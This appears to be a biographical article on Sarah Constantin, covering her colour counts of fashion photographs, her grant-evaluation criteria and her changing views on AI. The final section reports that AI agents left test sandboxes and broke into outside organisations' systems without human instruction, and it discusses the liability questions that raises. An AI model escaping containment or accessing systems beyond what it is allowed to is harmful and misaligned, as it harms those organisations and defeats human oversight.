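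The test is better evidence that the model was "consistent" than that it was "accurate". A model with a fixed bias will repeat it on every run, and Constantin had noticed that this one applied "olive green" to a wide range of greens, khakis and browns. She also had not finished that season's hand count, so she checked accuracy mainly against her impression, after a few thousand images, that there was a lot of burgundy and rust.

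Constantin did both counts for spring/summer 2026, which had over 13,000 images. In the hand count, she left out black, white, grey, brown and beige to save time, and counted each colour once per outfit. Pastels rose and bright colours fell.

| Colour | Method | Rank in spring/summer 2025 | Rank in spring/summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pastel yellow | By hand | 29 | 4 |
| Lavender | By hand | 26 | 13 |
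| Tan | GPT-4o | 21 | 11 |
| Hot pink | By hand | 9 | 18 |
| True orange | By hand | 12 | 25 |
| Bubblegum pink | By hand | 17 | 30 |

Constantin named pastel yellow her colour of the year. She gives that title to the colour she finds most characteristic of the season, which need not be the most common. Hot pink, her choice for 2025, was only the ninth most common in a count done by hand.

The two methods disagree for several reasons. GPT-4o puts many shades under "green" that Constantin would separate, and it splits others between synonyms such as "light" and "pale". Some colours are ambiguous. The model may also name a colour twice in one image, so that a red belt and red shoes count as two reds, which inflates the counts for colours common in accessories. This distorts the ranking within a season more than comparisons between seasons, because the code is the same for every season. Counting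 each name once per image would easily fix it.

Disagreements between the hand count and the automated count can change the conclusions. In spring/summer 2026, mustard yellow entered the top 30 in the hand count but dropped out of it in the automated one, and Constantin lists it among both the new colours and the lost ones. The main finding, the rise of pastel yellow, also comes from the hand count.

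The fall/winter 2026 analysis had no hand count. In *FW26 Color Stats*, Constantin reported a shift towards dark colours, the biggest change since the project began. "Jet black" came second and "charcoal black" seventh, though neither had been in the top 30 before. Part of this could be because GPT-4o had begun to describe black more precisely. But the darkening was probably real, because burgundy also replaced red as the leading non-neutral colour and many pastels disappeared.

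Constantin is more careful when counting things than when explaining their causes. In 2024 she suggested that muted colours reflected a more sober public mood, and noted that consumer confidence seemed to follow the same pattern. A shoe designer told her that colour trends depend on the supply and price of pigments and fabrics six months earlier. The writer Virginia Postrel rejected the idea that shoppers buy fewer bright clothes in hard times. Constantin said she would need more data, such as figures for the years after the 2008 crash.

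In later seasons, Constantin used the economy as an explanation when it fitted. She explained the pastels of spring/summer 2026 as a cautious response to weak luxury sales, but she called the bright colours of the previous spring a cultural trend, though they had also come at a weak time. When black took over as the luxury market was improving slightly, she called it a change of style. The counts cannot do much to test an economic theory that only has to explain some of the seasons.

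A more basic problem with the photographs, raised by a commenter, is that computer screens cannot show many of the highly saturated colours in real clothes. The commenter recommended measuring hues numerically instead of naming them, which would remove the trouble with synonyms but not the distortion in the pictures.

In October 2025, the data-visualisation site FlowingData linked to the project's spring/summer 2026 results in a short notice, *Fashion color counting*, which highlighted pastels and red.

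### Evaluating grants

Constantin's 2026 essay *Some Ways I Think About Evaluating Grant Applications* comes directly out of her work assessing applications for ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander, and for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). She wanted to explain where her tastes differed from other people's. The first of her fourteen criteria is that the money belongs to the donor. Giving is optional, as Constantin had also argued in the 2017 honesty dispute, and its purpose is to bring about things the donor wants to see. Evaluators should therefore look for projects that both they and the donor value, and outsiders have no authority to tell the donor what to care about.

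To compare projects, Constantin uses a framework that is common in effective altruism:

- Importance is the good done for each percentage of a problem solved.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved for each percentage increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources from each extra dollar or person.

Multiplying the three gives the good done per dollar or person. Constantin rarely assigns them numbers because she sees no principled way to measure every kind of good on one scale. Instead, she asks how much she or the donor would care if the project succeeded, how likely it is to succeed, and whether it would happen without the grant.

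Several of the other criteria favour work that is hard to fake. Anyone can visit a coworking space or attend an event, and theoretical research can go on for years without being tested against reality. Constantin likes technical work because it takes rare skill, and public collections of information because it is easy to tell whether they do what they are supposed to. She wants applicants to list concrete results, quickly discards low-effort applications and uses Pangram to detect AI-written text. She also needs a particular reason to donate to a business that could take an investment instead.

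Much of this matches the reviews. The 2018 pineal post has a section on funding, and Constantin chose the extract partly for its neglectedness, since there was so little research on it that a test would be informative. Her preference for visible results also fits her decision to set up an institute to repeat other people's experiments.

But Constantin relies far more on judgements about people when assessing grants. She gives applicants credit for "gumption" and for being people she already knows and trusts. She also treats skill and effort as a sign that a capable person believes in the project, which gives her some reason to believe in it too. Long effort is good evidence that someone believes in an idea, but much weaker evidence that the idea is right. Anisimov and Khavinson worked on pineal extracts for decades, so they would have done well by her standard, yet Constantin's own mouse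 study did not support their claims.

An evaluator cannot avoid this kind of evidence altogether, because a proposed project has no results yet. Finding out whether Constantin's tastes work would require following up both the grants she recommended and the ones she turned down. Although she asks applicants for their records, the essay doesn't include one of her own.

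## Writing about AI from 2017 to 2026

Constantin's record on AI is easier to check than her record on grants, because she published claims about what machines could not do and later withdrew some of them. She had already worked in machine learning for years when she made those claims.

### Effortless and effortful thought

In October 2017, Constantin published *Distinctions in Types of Thought* on Otium. In 2019, she restated one of its hypotheses, that machine learning could do effortless pattern recognition but that effortful attention was generally beyond it. She counted explicit reasoning, such as following an argument step by step, as a kind of effortful attention.

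The distinction does not depend on how difficult a task is. People use very subtle cues to tell friends from enemies, but Constantin expected other primates to be good at that too. Adding fractions takes only a few rules but requires deliberate thought. She considered arithmetic and the ability to follow an argument central to what separates humans from almost all other mammals.

### Reading GPT-2

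In February 2019 OpenAI released samples of text from GPT-2, and Constantin examined them in the Otium essay *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*. She focused on what the samples implied about the people reading them rather than on the machine learning.

The examples, which OpenAI admitted to having picked for their quality, imitated many genres. A story about the discovery of unicorns read like a science press release, a piece about stolen nuclear material read like news, and a homework assignment on the Civil War read like the work of a C student. They all looked normal to Constantin when she skimmed them.

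The passages stopped making sense when she concentrated. The scientist in the unicorn story names the animals "Ovid's Unicorn" after their distinctive horn, although Ovid has nothing to do with horns, and in the next sentence they have four. They supposedly originated when a human and a unicorn met, which requires a unicorn to exist already. In a *Lord of the Rings* pastiche, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. In an account of John F. Kennedy's resurrection, scientists look for brain tissue around his upper chest, and a human brain has a volume of one and a half cubic centimetres, roughly a thousandth of the real figure.

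A subtler error appeared in a sample about GPT-2 itself. The model joined two sentences with "that is", as if working without task-specific training data meant working without explicit rules. In nearly all these cases the words sound right together, and a reader notices the problem only by comparing the statements with each other or with known facts.

Constantin concluded that OpenAI could now pass the Turing test "against humans on autopilot". A machine passes a Turing test if people cannot tell it from a human. Some of her acquaintances found nothing odd in the samples even when she asked them to look for flaws. She found a sample about Spanish history obviously absurd, but she lost focus while reading one about video games, which interested her less, and saw nothing wrong with it.

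She then extended the point from reading to talking. The economist Robin Hanson had argued in *Better Babblers* that much human speech relies on simple correlations between words. He wrote that the typical student learns which terms go together, and gives the wrong answer whenever the right one differs from what those associations suggest. Constantin added that she had interviewed job applicants who all seemed bright, but most could not solve a simple maths problem. She had also taught schoolteachers who were witty and warm in conversation but very bad at formal mathematical reasoning, and had read blogs by people with intellectual disabilities and found them as funny and creative as anyone else's.

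From this she inferred that writing in a convincing style does not require human intelligence, if that means the ability to tell whether an argument makes sense. GPT-2 is good evidence for this, since it wrote in a convincing style without making sense. She also claimed that a lack of reasoning ability does not show in conversation at all, but she based this only on personal experience. Her applicants were also an unusual group, because people who reach an interview have usually passed some selection.

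Several readers disagreed with the further claim. One was shocked by it and recalled judging new classmates' ability within about a day, then later seeing a school's ability groups match those judgments with only a few big misses, but warned that this memory might be selective. Another had also met people who seemed dim in conversation and turned out to be dim. Constantin conceded that she had probably assumed her experience was "more universal than it is". She suggested that such readers were asking people probing questions, a gentler version of her interview problem, whereas she avoids pushing people when she is trying to be friendly.

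Another commenter thought that most people do understand the world deeply, but in informal terms, and treat mathematics as a separate skill for special settings. On this view, a bad maths score is weak evidence about general intelligence. Constantin replied that she meant arithmetic, not graduate mathematics. She said that most job applicants with advanced degrees in biology had failed a probability problem that only required them to tell which of two quantities was bigger.

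After Constantin compared GPT-2 to the average post on the blogging site Medium, another reader asked for examples, saying that human writing was rarely as incoherent as GPT-2's. She did not answer. The objection is a good one, because the skimming experiment shows that careless readers miss nonsense but doesn't show that careless writers produce the same kind of nonsense.

In the essay, Constantin advised readers to "default to null" when a passage makes no sense to them, treating it as one they have never read. She thought that readers usually "default to humility", assuming that the passage is true and that they have missed something. That assumption is unsafe once machines can produce endless fluent nonsense, because failing to follow a difficult argument feels the same as failing to follow an empty one. She feared that easily generated text would help people manipulate social movements,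 but hoped it might also teach readers to notice when they are not concentrating. She proposed testing whether people who can spot GPT-2's writing show more of the brain waves associated with focus.

The claim that explicit reasoning is generally beyond machine learning is now outdated. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's language model, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was released in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

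The advice on spotting machine text is also out of date, since a careful reader can no longer count on finding errors like four-horned unicorns. "Default to null" doesn't protect readers against clear, coherent statements that are false. But people still skim, and still mistake a familiar tone for an argument. In February 2023 the writer Patrick McKenzie (2023) recommended the essay as an account of why people overrate writing with little content, and thought it applied to much human writing as well.

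### The case against doom

Constantin made her scepticism more specific in *Why I Am Not an AI Doomer* (April 2023). A doomer expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Constantin largely accepted that it would be hard to align a superintelligent machine, meaning to give it goals compatible with human life, but she argued that the dangerous kind of machine was a long way off. The LessWrong link post *[Link] Sarah Constantin* summarised her as expecting agentic artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be more than ten years away. AGI is AI with the full range of human mental abilities, and "agentic" means it pursues goals of its own accord.

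In her account, agency depends on several abilities that language models did not have. An agent needs a model of the world, beyond knowledge of which words occur together. It also has to reason about cause and effect, because planning requires comparing what would happen under different actions. An observer can learn that two events go together, but usually has to intervene in one of them to find out whether it causes the other.

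Finally, an agent has to keep its goal when there is a change in its ontology, the set of concepts it uses to describe the world. Someone who wants a warm house still wants one after learning that heat is the motion of molecules. Constantin's example of a machine that fails at this was a chess engine, which generally can't apply what it learned in one notation to another. She concluded that nobody knew how to build a machine that would "pursue goals coherently and persistently".

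Constantin also argued that the field rewarded researchers for quick, incremental improvements to neural networks, and she saw little commercial reason to train robots, which could learn about causes by acting. The missing ideas would therefore have to come from a few "maverick dreamer types" willing to work for years without recognition. Such people tend to write their ideas down, so others could find these researchers and perhaps persuade them not to promote the dangerous ideas. This would require supporters and opponents of AI to stay on friendly terms.

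On LessWrong, one reader replied that an AI doesn't need to start with goals, because a prompt that calls for goal-directed behaviour will elicit it. Another pointed out that a machine can be given a task that requires agency without having any, and will then fail. The first reader said that the ability might be latent, and that nobody would be able to tell from a model's internals when it had appeared. The reader compared the situation to walking towards a cliff in the dark, and argued that one should not assume the edge is miles away.

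Another commenter objected to the chess example, pointing out that engineers can connect a chess program to a vision network and have it play from pictures of the board. A second replied that the result is two systems joined by code, and the chess program still could not read the pictures. A third did not think this mattered, since a brain has goals in the world even though its individual neurons do not. The third commenter's answer is better if the question is what a whole machine can do, but joining two programs by hand is still some way from building a machine that revises its own concepts.

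One commenter also replied that AI could learn about causes by playing video games, where it can act and see the results far more cheaply than with a robot. The same commenter expected investment in AI to grow so much that top researchers would work on whatever was missing. A year later, Constantin came round to a view similar to this second point.

The essay saddened one reader, who thought it defended the wrong position and argued that anyone who believed alignment was extremely hard and AGI far away should still be very worried. The objection is hard to rebut, because a long delay helps only if people use it to solve the problem or to stop developing AGI. Constantin's answer was to talk to a handful of researchers, a plan that depended on there being so few.

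### The revision of 2024

Constantin took back most of this in *Rethinking AI* in May 2024. She no longer believed that machine learning would fail to acquire whatever makes human intelligence special. She now thought the best bet was that the industry "will, sooner-or-later, create bona fide 'minds'", as intelligent as people in every sense, though she gave no date.

Her view of the industry had changed most. She had expected nobody to invest heavily in robots trained with AI, since they cost more than conventional ones and companies could earn plenty from chatbots. Then the robotics company Figure AI raised $675 million, and another, Skild, reportedly raised nearly $300 million. She had also assumed that working engineers and people who dreamed of AGI were separate groups, and that leaving the mainstream would end a researcher's career. But Richard Sutton, who wrote the standard textbook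 on reinforcement learning (training by reward), had co-founded an AGI company.

Constantin traced these mistakes to a general pessimism about institutions. Useful technologies such as nuclear power had stalled, so she expected people to be too lazy or conventional to do the obvious thing. She now thought she had neglected selection. Even if most people in a field are blinkered, those who are not will tend to win when there is a huge reward for building the most powerful system. Difficulty and expense can then delay a lucrative technology but not block it for good, unless someone prohibits it by force.

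This is a strong reason to expect that people will try every plausible route to AGI, but a weaker reason to expect that one will work, since investors also put a lot of money into things that fail. Constantin also gave up a separate reason for feeling safe. She used to think that anyone with enough insight to get past the limits of language models would see that superintelligence was a terrible idea, but she had since met people who seemed insightful and wanted to build it.

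She still believed that mastering the physical world requires contact with it. In her opinion, a language model trained only on digital data would not invent molecular nanotechnology, because papers and manuals leave out too much of what an experimenter needs to know. She was also willing to bet that every drug entering clinical trials would have been tested outside a living body, for instance on cells in a dish, before it was tested on animals. That forecast is easy to check, but such tests are routine, so it could come true even if AI did nearly all the work of finding the drugs.

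She also still thought agency was special in some way she did not fully understand. She thought it might include an awareness of one's own existence, which a machine would need before it could reliably protect itself or gather resources. She did not think any current model had it. A reader compared language models to the part of the mind that can hold a simple conversation while half asleep but can't do maths, a comparison close to Constantin's own in 2019. The reader found this frightening, and expected superhuman AGI less than five years after a breakthrough in agency.

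Constantin wrote that she was still not worried about the risk itself "on an emotional level" and that her sympathies lay mostly with developers rather than activists who wanted regulation. Her considered opinion was less settled, and she wrote of what would happen after AGI, "I don't currently know what I think". She had previously regarded the subject as close to theology, but she thought that if anyone could know the answer in advance, it would have to be by reasoning without much evidence. She distrusted such reasoning but wanted to attempt it.

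Constantin's starting questions included how likely a nonhuman mind is to have goals that rule out human life, or the life of successors that people would consider worthy, and whether an AI with such a rigid goal would be too inflexible to get much done in the real world. She also asked what people select for when they train models and choose which to buy. If the market keeps the products people like, it might favour friendly AI by default, though she left open how far that argument goes. An obvious weakness is that buyers can only select for behaviour they can see.

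### Building with language models

Three weeks after *Rethinking AI*, Constantin published *Fine-Tuning LLMs For Style Transfer*, subtitled "Why haven't you made your own fine-tune yet?" Fine-tuning a language model means training it further on a small set of examples, in this case so that it writes in a particular style. In 2019, Constantin had been struck by how well a model could copy a style without making sense. Now copying a style was the goal, and the writer could make sure the text made sense. By mid-July the post had 61 likes, compared with 43 for *Rethinking AI*. Constantin was already using a language model to count colours in fashion photographs.

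In September 2025 Constantin wrote about making a whole program in *I Vibecoded a Dispute Resolution App*, which describes what she had learned from "noodling around with Claude". Vibecoding means describing software to a language model in ordinary words and letting the model write the code. Much of her earlier writing had been about how people should disagree. Less than three months before, in *Tech for Thinking*, she had asked who was working on technology to help people reason.

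In 2026 Constantin and "my buddy Claude Fable", one of Anthropic's models, made an app that produces a daily digest of news and science. Constantin valued the information on Twitter but disliked the hostility and the time it took. The app deals with both problems, but it means that software selects what the reader sees. This makes her advice from 2019 harder to follow, since a reader can't puzzle over a passage the software has left out.

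She also used Claude for most of the research behind a 2026 post on legal liability for AI agents, and invited corrections from legal experts. She treated it as already familiar that experimental agents "sometimes break out of their sandboxes and do cyberattacks". A sandbox is a closed environment for testing software. *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), describes two sets of cases. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had left a sandbox and breached the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company, without direct human instruction. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests.

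These incidents count against what Constantin wrote in 2023 about machines and goals, because an agent has to pursue a goal through several steps to get out of one system and into another. They don't show that the models were aware of their own existence, which she suggested in 2024 might be part of agency.

Cohen and colleagues asked whether a company is liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, for a break-in that its agent carried out and no employee ordered. Much of that law applies to people who knowingly or intentionally enter a computer system, and a developer whose agent escapes from a test may have intended only to run the test.
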